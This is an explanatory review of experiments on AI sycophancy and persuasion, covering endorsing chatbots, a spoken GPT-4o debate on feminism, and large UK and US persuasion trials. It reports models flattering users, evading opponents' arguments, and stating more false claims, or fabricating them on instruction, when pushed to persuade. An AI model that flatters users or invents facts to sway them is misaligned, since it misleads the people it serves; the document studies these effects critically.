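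Cheng, Lee and colleagues published three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in *Science* in March 2026. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person found in the wrong in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a live model that took one of those two attitudes. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the researchers explain that they looked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to leave room for beliefs to change.

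People who discussed their own conflict with the endorsing model rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a 7-point scale than people who used the critical model (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). The differences were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, at 2.07 and 1.55 points for feeling in the right and 1.34 and 1.04 points for willingness to repair. In one of those experiments, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply. They trusted the reply more than the other participants did, but it affected their judgments about equally.

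Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and included no neutral reply, because they found that people often read neutral responses as implicit approval. The 1.03-point difference is therefore between people who were endorsed and people who were criticized, and some of it may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, the endorsing model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so it is a fair stand-in for what people normally encounter.

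Participants also trusted the endorsing model more, by 6 to 9% depending on the measure, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. This resembles the credit that Hollander thought group members earn by conforming. The experiments didn't have the model disagree with participants afterwards, so they don't show whether the added trust would have made it more persuasive.

### Agreement that comes with information

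The most serious counter-evidence comes from an experiment that compared sycophantic advice with no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chat, after chatting with an ordinary version of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or after chatting with a version whose instructions encouraged it to make them feel confident in their leaning.

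The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect, which shows that sycophancy did push people toward their leanings. But even the more sycophantic chatbot left choices no more polarised than they were without a conversation.

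This result is compatible with the sampling model, because the model's sycophantic chatbot shows the user only what fits their hypothesis. A real chatbot that gives 38% of its considerations to the other side may still mention several that the user had never thought of. The participants had also first seen each decision only minutes earlier. A person who has argued about gun control for years has probably heard most of the arguments a chatbot could raise against their view, so the moderating effect may be weaker in such cases. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found the effect in both moral and non-moral tasks.

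Their participants also became more confident in their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others, while the chatbot was drawing them away from their initial leanings. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy also improved by 0.12 standard deviations, so the extra confidence had some basis. In the number game, by contrast, confidence grew among people who were still wrong.

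### What a measure of user movement has to include

The share formula from the opening section is undefined when the user and the model start in agreement, and it is misleading when the model adopts the user's view. Suppose the user rates the driving charge at 2 and the model starts at 8. The model gives in at once and spends the rest of the conversation listing the charge's faults, and the user finishes at 1. The user's share of the gap is minus one sixth, the same as if the model had argued for the charge throughout and annoyed the user into opposing it more.

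A study can separate these outcomes by recruiting people who start in agreement with the model as well as people who don't, and by asking for confidence along with position, before and after. On the 0-to-10 scale, the change in extremity is the user's final distance from the midpoint minus the initial one:

$$\text{change in extremity}=|u_1-5|-|u_0-5|$$

This formula can't replace the signed change in position, because it gives zero for a user who goes from 2 to 8 and has changed sides completely. It also misses users who start at 0 or 10 and become surer, which is another reason to record confidence. Where a question has a correct answer, accuracy shows whether a rise in confidence was justified. A group that has no conversation on the topic is still necessary, because Conlon and Schwardmann's results show that a chatbot can look polarising compared with a critical one and moderating compared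 with no chatbot.

Even when agreement changes a user's beliefs a lot, the direction of the change depends on the user's starting view, whereas persuasion moves users toward the model's own view. A chatbot that validates its users pushes supporters and opponents of gun control in opposite directions, while one that argues for gun control pushes both groups toward it. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by running the same model with users on both sides and checking whether it pushes them in opposite directions. The distinction is less clear if a model agrees selectively. A chatbot that encouraged supporters of gun control and stayed neutral with opponents would never contradict anyone, but across all its users it would shift opinion toward gun control.

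## A spoken debate experiment that separated flattery from argument

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had one model discuss a question with users on both sides of it, then analysed how the model argued. The 616 participants, all in the UK, rated whether feminism has gone too far on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Nearly three quarters then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, and everyone rated it again.

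The experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups. In one group, GPT-4o was told that it supported the view that feminism had gone too far, and in another, that feminism had not gone far enough. In both, it was told to "maintain your stance, if tenable", but it was not told to persuade anyone. In the third group, it was given only the topic. Participants in the control group had no conversation but recorded a short statement of their views, because talking about a question can change a person's opinion even when nobody answers.

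GPT-4o was not asked to rate the question, so the experiment measures how users' positions changed but not how the model's did. The evidence about the model's position comes from the transcripts.

### How far opinions moved

| Group | People | Average change | Effect compared with control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 164 | −0.22 | |
| "Not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 (−1.29 to −0.64) |
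| No assigned position | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 (−0.66 to −0.09) |
| "Too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 (0.14 to 0.62) |

The last column gives regression estimates, adjusted for starting opinion, for someone who started at the midpoint of the scale. The control group drifted slightly toward "not far enough" just by recording their views. About half of the "too far" effect offset that drift, and the "too far" group ended up only 0.18 points higher than it began.

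Frantzi and colleagues emphasise that, compared with no conversation, GPT-4o moved opinion further when it argued "not far enough" than when it argued "too far". But GPT-4o with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Relative to that shift, the "not far enough" instruction moved people about 0.59 points further, and the "too far" instruction moved them about 0.75 points the other way. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. The two instructions may have been equally effective, and the lopsided result may reflect the influence GPT-4o had without either instruction.

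Starting opinion also mattered. If *u*0 is a participant's first rating, the estimated effect of the "not far enough" conversation is

$$-0.96-0.25\,(u_0-5)$$

Someone who began at 8, and so disagreed with the model, moved about 1.7 points toward it. Someone who began at 2 moved only 0.2 points. In the "too far" group, someone who began at 2 disagreed with the model and moved about 0.6 points toward it.

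In the group where GPT-4o had no assigned position, there is no sign that it drove critics and supporters of feminism apart. By the same kind of calculation, it moved people at 8 down by about 0.7 points and left people at 2 where they were. That difference between the two sides is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant in an alternative analysis designed for scales with fixed ends.

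About 29% of those who passed the first attention check dropped out or were missing from the final sample for other reasons, mostly technical. Participants gave their second rating right after talking, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes lasted.

### What the coders looked for

Frantzi and colleagues distinguish what a model argues from how it handles the person it is talking to. A model can contradict a user on feminism while praising their insight and softening every objection. To capture both, the researchers drew up a list of six techniques:

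- validation, which is enthusiastic praise for what the user said
- evidence that the user had not mentioned
- leading questions
- hedging
- pivoting, or changing the subject to avoid an argument
- reframing, which restates the user's point in different terms

For example, if a user complained that men get the blame for everything, a model might reframe that as a concern about whether the movement is inclusive. Each technique in a conversation was also coded for whether it mainly strengthened or weakened the user's claim.

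Two further yes-or-no judgments, made about the conversation as a whole, were whether the model had addressed the reasons the user first gave for their opinion and whether it had been socially sycophantic. A conversation counted as sycophantic if it showed at least two signs from a list that included five or more instances of praise, objections that the model hedged throughout or dropped when the user resisted, and frequent shifts away from difficult arguments.

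This definition doesn't fully separate flattery from argument, because it counts dropping an objection under pressure as a sign of sycophancy, and a model that does this has also stopped arguing. The threshold is also low, since a chatty model can easily praise a user five times in ten minutes.

Another company's model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded all 452 conversations. One of the researchers had coded 57 of them by hand, using 38 to refine Gemini's instructions and the other 19 to check its coding. Gemini's codes for sycophancy matched the researcher's in 18 of those 19.

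### Sycophancy and opinion change

Gemini detected sycophancy in 98.2% of conversations with no assigned position, 87.4% of the "not far enough" ones and 86.9% of the "too far" ones. After adjusting for group and starting opinion, Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change (b = −0.05, standard error 0.25).

The 95% interval around that estimate runs from about −0.54 to +0.44. It includes effects as large as those of the "too far" conversation and the conversation with no assigned position, which the researchers both count as real persuasion. The interval is wide because few conversations were not sycophantic. The percentages imply only about 40 of the 452, with just three from the group with no assigned position. Many of those 40 probably still contained validation, since between 94% and 99% of conversations in each group did. GPT-4o also spoke to everyone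 in a voice set to a "cheerful positive tone". The estimate therefore compares very accommodating conversations with slightly less accommodating ones.

The coding is least reliable for those 40 conversations. Of the 19 test transcripts, Gemini marked two as not sycophantic. The first researcher agreed about one of them, and a second human coder considered all 19 sycophantic. Coders can easily reach high overall agreement when they label nearly every transcript sycophantic.

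A single coefficient could also hide a real effect. If the outcome was the rating on the feminism scale, as in the main analysis, a positive b means movement toward "too far". If flattery made GPT-4o more persuasive, it would lower ratings in the "not far enough" group and raise them in the "too far" group. These two effects would largely cancel because the groups had similar numbers of non-sycophantic conversations, about 19 and 18. A better test would measure movement toward the model's assigned position, or estimate the effect of sycophancy separately in each group.

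Frantzi and colleagues also used these data to test whether the effect of sycophancy depended on starting opinion, and estimated that it changed by −0.13 for each point on the scale (standard error 0.09). The estimate would be positive if flattery pushed people further toward the end they already favoured. The upper end of its interval is only about +0.05, which would mean an average outward push of 0.15 points for people three points from the midpoint. Any reinforcement is therefore probably small, although the estimate depends on the same 40 conversations.

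The experiment did not assign sycophancy at random, so users may also have influenced it. A stubborn user gives the model more chances to drop an objection, which makes the conversation more likely to count as sycophantic, but is also hard to persuade. Flattery could therefore help persuasion in any given conversation and still show no overall association with it. The experiment also used a model that has since been retired and covered only one topic, on which people may hesitate to say what they think.

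### What flattery did seem to change

Participants in sycophantic conversations rated the model's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs on a scale from 0 to 10. They also rated their feelings 1.90 points more positive and the conversation 1.70 points more persuasive. All three differences were highly significant, so the 40 conversations were enough to detect a large association. The conversations rule out a similarly large effect on opinion, but not an effect of half a point.

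How persuaded people felt was a poor guide to how much their opinions had changed. Ratings of persuasiveness didn't differ significantly between the three conversation groups, although the actual effects ranged from −0.96 to +0.38. Only 80 of the 452 people who talked to GPT-4o said it had opposed their view, although 288 of them talked to a model with an assigned position and starting opinions covered the whole scale. The "poker face" in the title refers to the model's friendly manner, which stays the same whether it is arguing well or badly.

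The link between flattery and good feeling could arise because users who already agree with the model give it more to praise and enjoy the conversation more. Conlon and Schwardmann, who did assign sycophancy at random, found that participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary version was already flattering, and they suggest that current chatbots may be close to the amount of validation people like best. Both results could hold, because Frantzi and colleagues compared a lot of flattery with somewhat less, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a lot with even more.

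Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also shows why random assignment alone doesn't isolate the effect of flattery. Their sycophantic instructions made the chatbot more agreeable and flattering but also changed its arguments. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, and the sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. That change in content could entirely explain why the sycophantic version had a weaker moderating effect.

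### Warmth, listening and rapport in other experiments

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied the manner of a conversation more directly. Some participants talked to a warm chatbot and others to a less warm one, and some got answers fitted to their own context. The study measured persuasion by how much the conversation changed participants' confidence. Warmth by itself made the chatbot less persuasive, and so did fitting answers to the user, but the combination was more persuasive than those separate effects would predict. Neither feature significantly changed trust, although one would expect warmth to persuade by increasing it. The changes also affected the length and readability of the answers, so the results can't be attributed to warmth alone.

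Sun and Wang (2026) studied attitudes toward self-driving cars. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, a model that agreed without flattering gained trust, while attitudes stayed largely the same.

One experiment offers more support for rapport. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) put each participant in a text conversation with two AI agents, one trying to persuade and the other playing a fellow listener. Participants changed their attitudes more when the fellow listener was persuaded, and most when the conversation had also begun with an icebreaker. They changed their attitudes less when the fellow listener resisted. Sasaki interprets these results as conformity to the other listener. The icebreaker may have worked by increasing the other listener's influence, in which case rapport would have helped persuasion only indirectly.

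The idea that people must feel heard before they change their minds is popular with political campaigners and mediators. The field experiment in *Listen for a change?* tested whether listening makes a persuader more effective. According to Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, the results suggest that listening can improve the connection between two people without making persuasion more effective. What the persuader says, particularly in personal stories, may matter more.

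*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial with 2,028 UK adults. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted that direction at different strengths to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to warm and sociable. They randomly assigned each participant to one version for conversations every weekday. Some participants discussed politics and others discussed emotional topics. The design suits the question because it varies warmth gradually, so the study doesn't have to depend on a few conversations that happened to contain less flattery. Frantzi and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that a chatbot can become more appealing without becoming more useful.

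Rapport could matter for behaviour even if it does little for opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), attitudes shifted more where people reported learning more (r = 0.85), which fits the view that persuasion comes mostly from information. But learning did not predict behaviour such as signing a petition (r = −0.16). Finding no effect of flattery on opinions therefore doesn't show that flattery has no effect on what people do.

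### Why GPT-4o argued one side better than the other

The transcripts are more revealing about the interference hypothesis, the idea that learning to agree weakens the ability to argue. They show what GPT-4o did when a user disagreed with its assigned position:

| | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the reasons of users who agreed with it | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| Addressed the reasons of users who disagreed | 82.7% | 24.5% |
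| Introduced new evidence | 98% | 88% |

In the "too far" group, GPT-4o hedged in 89% of conversations and pivoted in 55%. In the other two groups, it hedged in 56% to 66% and pivoted in 21% to 27%.

GPT-4o took up the objections of more than four in five opponents when it argued "not far enough", which is evidence against the idea that approval training left it generally unable to argue with people who resist. If it had, GPT-4o should have avoided its opponents' reasons in both groups, since the model was the same and the instructions differed only in the position they named. A smaller general difficulty is still possible, because even in the "not far enough" group it engaged with opponents 12 points less often than with supporters. The experiment also had no version of GPT-4o without approval training, so it can't show whether the model would otherwise have argued better on both sides.

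Frantzi and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well the assigned position matched the model's own tendency. On their account, GPT-4o's default position is closer to "not far enough", and the model became evasive when it had to argue against that position. They infer this default only indirectly, from how opinions moved when the model had no assignment. Asking GPT-4o for its view in a fresh conversation would have measured it more directly.

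Another possible explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that there are fewer good arguments for "too far", or fewer that appear often in a model's training data. A human debater with no view on the matter might then struggle in the same way. The instructions could have contributed too, because "if tenable" allows a model to give up a position it can't defend, which matters more when the position is hard to defend. The opponents were also different people with different reasons. Someone who believes feminism has not gone far enough may talk about their own experience of discrimination, which is harder to rebut politely than a general complaint about the movement.

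Coding errors may explain some of the contrast. Gemini coded the model as failing to address the user's reasons in three of the 19 test transcripts. The first researcher agreed about two of them, and the second coder found no such failures in the 19. The 24.5% figure could therefore be too low, especially if Gemini more readily codes arguments as evasive when it has learned to avoid them. But coding errors could explain the 58-point gap only if they differed greatly between the two positions.

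Frantzi and colleagues also report that validation, evidence and reframing tended to occur together in the "not far enough" conversations, with correlations from .57 to .66. They interpret this as more integrated argument, but the finding is much weaker than it looks because nearly all of these conversations contained all three techniques. The same correlations would arise if two of the 151 transcripts lacked all three and four others lacked just one.

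Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured models' default positions directly and used many questions, so their results depend less on the arguments available for any one topic. They put 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models, including GPT-4o, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated each other from both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. All four were more persuasive when they defended their default position.

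That agrees with Frantzi and colleagues' explanation, but the quality of the arguments does not. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model without knowing which matched that model's default position, it rated those *against* the default as clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence and engaged more with the opponent. The opinions of the judge, Haiku, may explain why the better-rated arguments lost. Depending on the format, Haiku chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, whoever was arguing. If Haiku shared the debaters' default positions, the debaters would win more often when defending them, even with worse arguments.

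So arguing against a default position does not always make a model evasive. Carro and colleagues' debaters faced another model and had no human user to please, whereas GPT-4o was talking to a person and had instructions to keep the conversation going. When Carro and colleagues let models choose a side and described a judge who disagreed with the models' default, the models often chose the judge's side, which suggests that the listener matters too. Approval training might interfere little when a model defends a view it would express anyway, and make it evasive only when it must oppose both its own default and the person it is talking to. That interference would be narrower than originally hypothesized.

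It is still unclear how much the evasion reduced persuasion. Frantzi and colleagues tested whether sycophancy was associated with opinion change, but do not report testing whether addressing the user's reasons was. The evasive "too far" conversations moved people about as far as the well-argued ones on the other side, when both are compared with the conversation with no assigned position.

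## Which skills changed people's minds in large persuasion experiments

Praise, evidence and reframing occurred together in nearly all the conversations about feminism, so the transcripts couldn't show which of them changed people's opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested several persuasion skills separately by assigning them at random. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues.

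Participants rated how much they agreed with a position on one issue, from 0 to 100, and explained their opinion in writing. They then exchanged text messages with a model for two to ten turns and rated the position again. The model had instructions to defend a particular position, which some participants already agreed with. The effect of each version of the conversation is its participants' average final rating minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across versions, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed.

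GPT-4o persuaded people more through conversation than with a 200-word message it had written, moving them 2.94 points further, an increase of 41%. Jiang and colleagues found no significant advantage for conversation over a static statement, but a difference of 2.94 points would be only about 0.12 on their 5-point scale, less than the standard error in their experiment.

### What a profile of the listener added

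To test personalisation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant and withheld it from others. In the simplest method, they put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models further on past conversations, about half of which came with the participant's opinions and details such as age, education and party. In the third, a reward model used the same kind of information to choose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies.

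Personalisation added 0.43 points on average across all three methods (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. The benefit is real but is about a twentieth of the average effect, so the personalised chatbot in Jiang and colleagues' debates is unlikely to have had a large persuasive advantage that their small sample missed.

The comparison measures what a profile adds to a model that is already talking to the person. A model without a profile still processes every message, and the first one may show that the user is worried about what the driving charge would cost night workers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives some evidence that models use what users tell them. Its two persuasion experiments, with 19,145 people, covered raising the US minimum wage and in-state college tuition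 for immigrants without legal status. The models' instructions described no individual user, but GPT-5.2 rated the transcripts of the second experiment and scored every model between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5 for responding directly to what the user had said.

So 0.43 points is a limit on the value of a dossier, but listener modelling as a whole could be much more valuable. To measure that, an experimenter would have to stop the model from using the user's replies, for example by having it write each argument before it sees the latest one.

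### Framing and rapport on instruction

Each conversation in the UK trials also used one of eight strategies, chosen at random:

| Strategy | What the instructions told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones |
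| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the user's core moral values |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views and listen before arguing |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques found in UK parliamentary debates |
| Combined | Use any or none of the strategies above, as it saw fit |

Moral reframing is the most direct test of framing. A model using it might tell a user who cares about family life that the driving charge would let children walk to school safely, and tell a user who cares about self-reliance that drivers should pay for the road space they use. Earlier experiments generally found that moral reframing works, but in these trials it was significantly less persuasive than the basic instruction.

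Deep canvassing, a method from political campaigning, also did significantly worse than the basic instruction. People's Action Institute's *Deep Canvass Institute 2021-2023 Impact Report* describes it as a conversation between two people in which the canvasser listens without judgement and shares heartfelt stories. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the in-person version the "gold standard" for lasting attitude change on polarising topics.

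The poor result may be due more to the time listening takes than to any harm from rapport. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, and a model that spends the first three asking questions has only four left to make its case. The instruction also covered only part of the method, since storytelling was a separate strategy. Canvassers aim for lasting change, but the comparison between strategies used ratings people gave right after the conversation.

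The combined strategy let the model choose its approach, so a model that understood its listener well could have picked whatever suited that person. Compared with the basic instruction, the information strategy did 2.29 points better and the next-best strategy 1.37 points better, so the combined strategy must have fallen at least 0.9 points short of the information strategy. Either the models were poor at choosing an approach for each person, or the same approach was best for nearly everyone.

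### Facts, and how many of them were true

The information strategy moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Chen and colleagues reused its wording and printed it in full. The prompt instructs the model to act as a canvasser who specialises in information, lead with the most compelling evidence, cite specific studies, and build a logical case without relying on emotional appeals. It also instructs the model to concentrate on facts the user is unlikely to know and to address common misconceptions, so even this strategy requires some idea of what the user already believes.

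Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87). Strategies that led the models to make more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim (0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, the information strategy's 2.29-point advantage corresponds to seven or eight extra claims. Differences in the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested.

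The researchers randomised the strategies but not the number of claims. Telling a model to provide evidence also changes its tone and the length of its replies, so the 0.30 points may include the effects of these and other things that tend to accompany facts.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims accurate, but the share fell when the most persuasive models followed the information strategy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62%, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5, it was 56% compared with 70% in one study, and 72% compared with 82% in another.

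This raises the possibility that false claims are more persuasive, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information strategy, a difference that could be due to chance. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it barely tested the idea. A comparison of all the versions in the trials provides better evidence. Among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. The errors look like a side effect of pushing a model to produce more facts than it can reliably state accurately.

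### Where the information strategy failed

Chen and colleagues tested newer models and found no overall advantage for the information strategy. In their second experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's initial view. They measured how much each version increased the share of people who took the chatbot's side, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain instruction | Information strategy |
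|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Asking for more facts nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect. In the first experiment, the effect of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, fell less, from 17.1 to 12.7. These experiments covered only two issues, while the UK trials covered 707. The plain instruction also asked for concise replies, so the two instructions differed in more than the information they requested. Still, the result shows that asking a model for more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

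The same transcripts offer some support for rapport. Users moved an average of 0.12 points further toward the chatbot's position, on a 5-point attitude scale, for each extra point GPT-5.2 gave the conversation for affirming their concerns and feelings. Ratings for citing sources and numbers were not associated with movement. But as in the feminism conversations, users' reactions also affect what a chatbot writes. Chen and colleagues found less persuasion in conversations where the chatbot challenged the user and more where it called for action, as one would expect if chatbots argue with people who resist and suggest petitions to people who already agree.

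Comparing models avoids part of this problem and gives less support to the idea that rapport persuades. Grok 4 scored highest for rapport under both instructions but was the least persuasive of the four models. Gemini 3 scored lowest and was about as persuasive as GPT-5. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but affirming users more than the other models did was not enough to make Grok more persuasive than them.

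The information strategy lowered GPT-5's rapport score from 3.25 to 2.69 out of 5, the largest drop of any model. If the association between rapport and attitude change were entirely causal, this drop would have reduced GPT-5's effect on attitudes by about 0.07 points on the 5-point scale. Loss of rapport could therefore explain a little of GPT-5's decline in persuasiveness, but probably not most of it.

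### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the UK trials, compared models with people who are good at persuasion. It reports three experiments on political attitudes and one on charitable giving. The 6,923 people on the receiving end didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model. In the attitude experiments, all the models used the information strategy. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI moved it.

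| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned to train for about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then used more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which wasn't statistically significant, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

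The unrestricted model had an advantage because it replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half and averaged 54 words. The researchers therefore added a restricted version of the AI, which took 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words per message. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

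The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. It also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver.

The number of claims clearly matters, but it doesn't fully explain the results. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The restricted AI made 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the debaters. So the debaters either were more persuasive per claim or persuaded people partly by other means. The restriction also didn't isolate the effect of information, because short messages leave less room to acknowledge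 the user's concerns, and participants did feel less understood.

The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a randomised comparison, but it suggests that the weak results for framing and rapport aren't unique to language models.

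In the experiment on giving, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. An earlier study found that learning from a chatbot did not predict political action, so the kind of information may matter for behaviour. However, participants also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers, and the experiment didn't test Claude without the facts.

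### How long the changes lasted

In the UK trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. The contest with experts had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared by the time the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

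A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, even when the persuader is very good. The AI kept at least as large a share of its initial effect as the human persuaders did. Opinion changes made without much thought tend to fade faster, so this result counts against the suspicion that people give way to a flood of text from an AI without thinking it through. The follow-ups don't show whether opinion changes from deep canvassing would have lasted longer than those from facts.

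### What this means for the shared-skills hypothesis

The shared-skills hypothesis predicts that listener modelling, framing and rapport should help a model persuade users, because they also help it please them. In the UK trials, a profile of the listener helped only slightly, and instructions to use moral reframing or to listen first made the models less persuasive. Of the eight strategies, supplying information helped most. A model can agree with a user that the driving charge looks like a mistake without supplying any information about traffic, buses or night shifts. Training a model to agree would therefore give it little practice in supplying information.

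A model can back up its agreement with evidence. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts drove attitudes further apart, while validation mostly made the conversation more pleasant. A model that finds five facts to support the user's view could probably find five against it. If sycophancy and persuasion share a skill, selecting and presenting facts is at least as good a candidate as the social skills in the hypothesis.

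These trials can't rule out a role for the social skills, because telling a model to use a skill is different from training it in that skill. A model that is bad at moral reframing will do it badly when told to, so the result reflects the model's limits more than the technique's. Bad reframing may even be worse than none if the user notices that the model has guessed their values wrongly. In the same trials, post-training for persuasion made the models more persuasive, which suggests that training can improve a model in ways that a short instruction can't.

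The basic instruction also didn't remove rapport or listener modelling from the conversation. Most of these models had already been post-trained as chat assistants, so they were probably polite and attentive under all eight strategies. The experiment measured the effect of adding more, but the politeness and attentiveness already present could matter a great deal even if adding more does nothing. Testing this would require a version of the model that was cold or ignored what the user wrote.

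Finally, the trials tracked belief change only in the user. Chen and colleagues checked whether their chatbots carried out the task of persuading, and in the second experiment they did in all but one conversation. But a chatbot can accept that task and still concede most of its case by the sixth message, and neither team measured how often that happened.

### What models do when nobody asks them to persuade

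All these models were told to persuade, which is unusual outside an experiment. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what models do without that instruction. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, and simulated 6,000 conversations in which a language model also played the user. The simulated users responded in 15 different styles, such as venting, arguing or telling an anecdote. Five models answered them, and were told to be persuasive in only some of the conversations. One of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used a list of 40 persuasion techniques to label every reply, including its own.

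Without instructions to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies contained at least one technique. The list of techniques includes appeals to logic, which almost any helpful explanation contains, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. People used at least one technique in 63.4% of their replies to the same Reddit posts, but this comparison doesn't adjust for length, and chatbot replies tend to be longer.

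Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and framing in 34.3%. When the models were instructed to persuade, logical appeals rose to 77.4% and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, while they almost stopped prompting users to reflect. Models thus seem to rely on reasoning and evidence in ordinary conversation too, and to push more in one direction when told to persuade. Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence than the other models, while Alibaba's Qwen3 used more affirmation and positive emotion. This difference suggests that a developer's training choices influence which techniques a model uses.

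On mental health, the models' replies were closer to social sycophancy. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall, and affirmation and compliments were also more common. The user's style mattered much less than the topic. Models gave more compliments to users who told an anecdote and cited more evidence to users who asked about facts, but logical appeals remained the most common technique for every style. The models may adapt less to the person than to the subject, although the simulated users may also have been too alike to call for different treatment.

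Poungpeth and colleagues had no human participants, so the audit can't show whether any of these techniques persuaded anyone. The labels for encouragement and affirmation also don't record whether the model held a view that differed from the user's. For example, a reply that encourages a user to see a doctor could receive the same label as one that encourages them to stop taking their medication.

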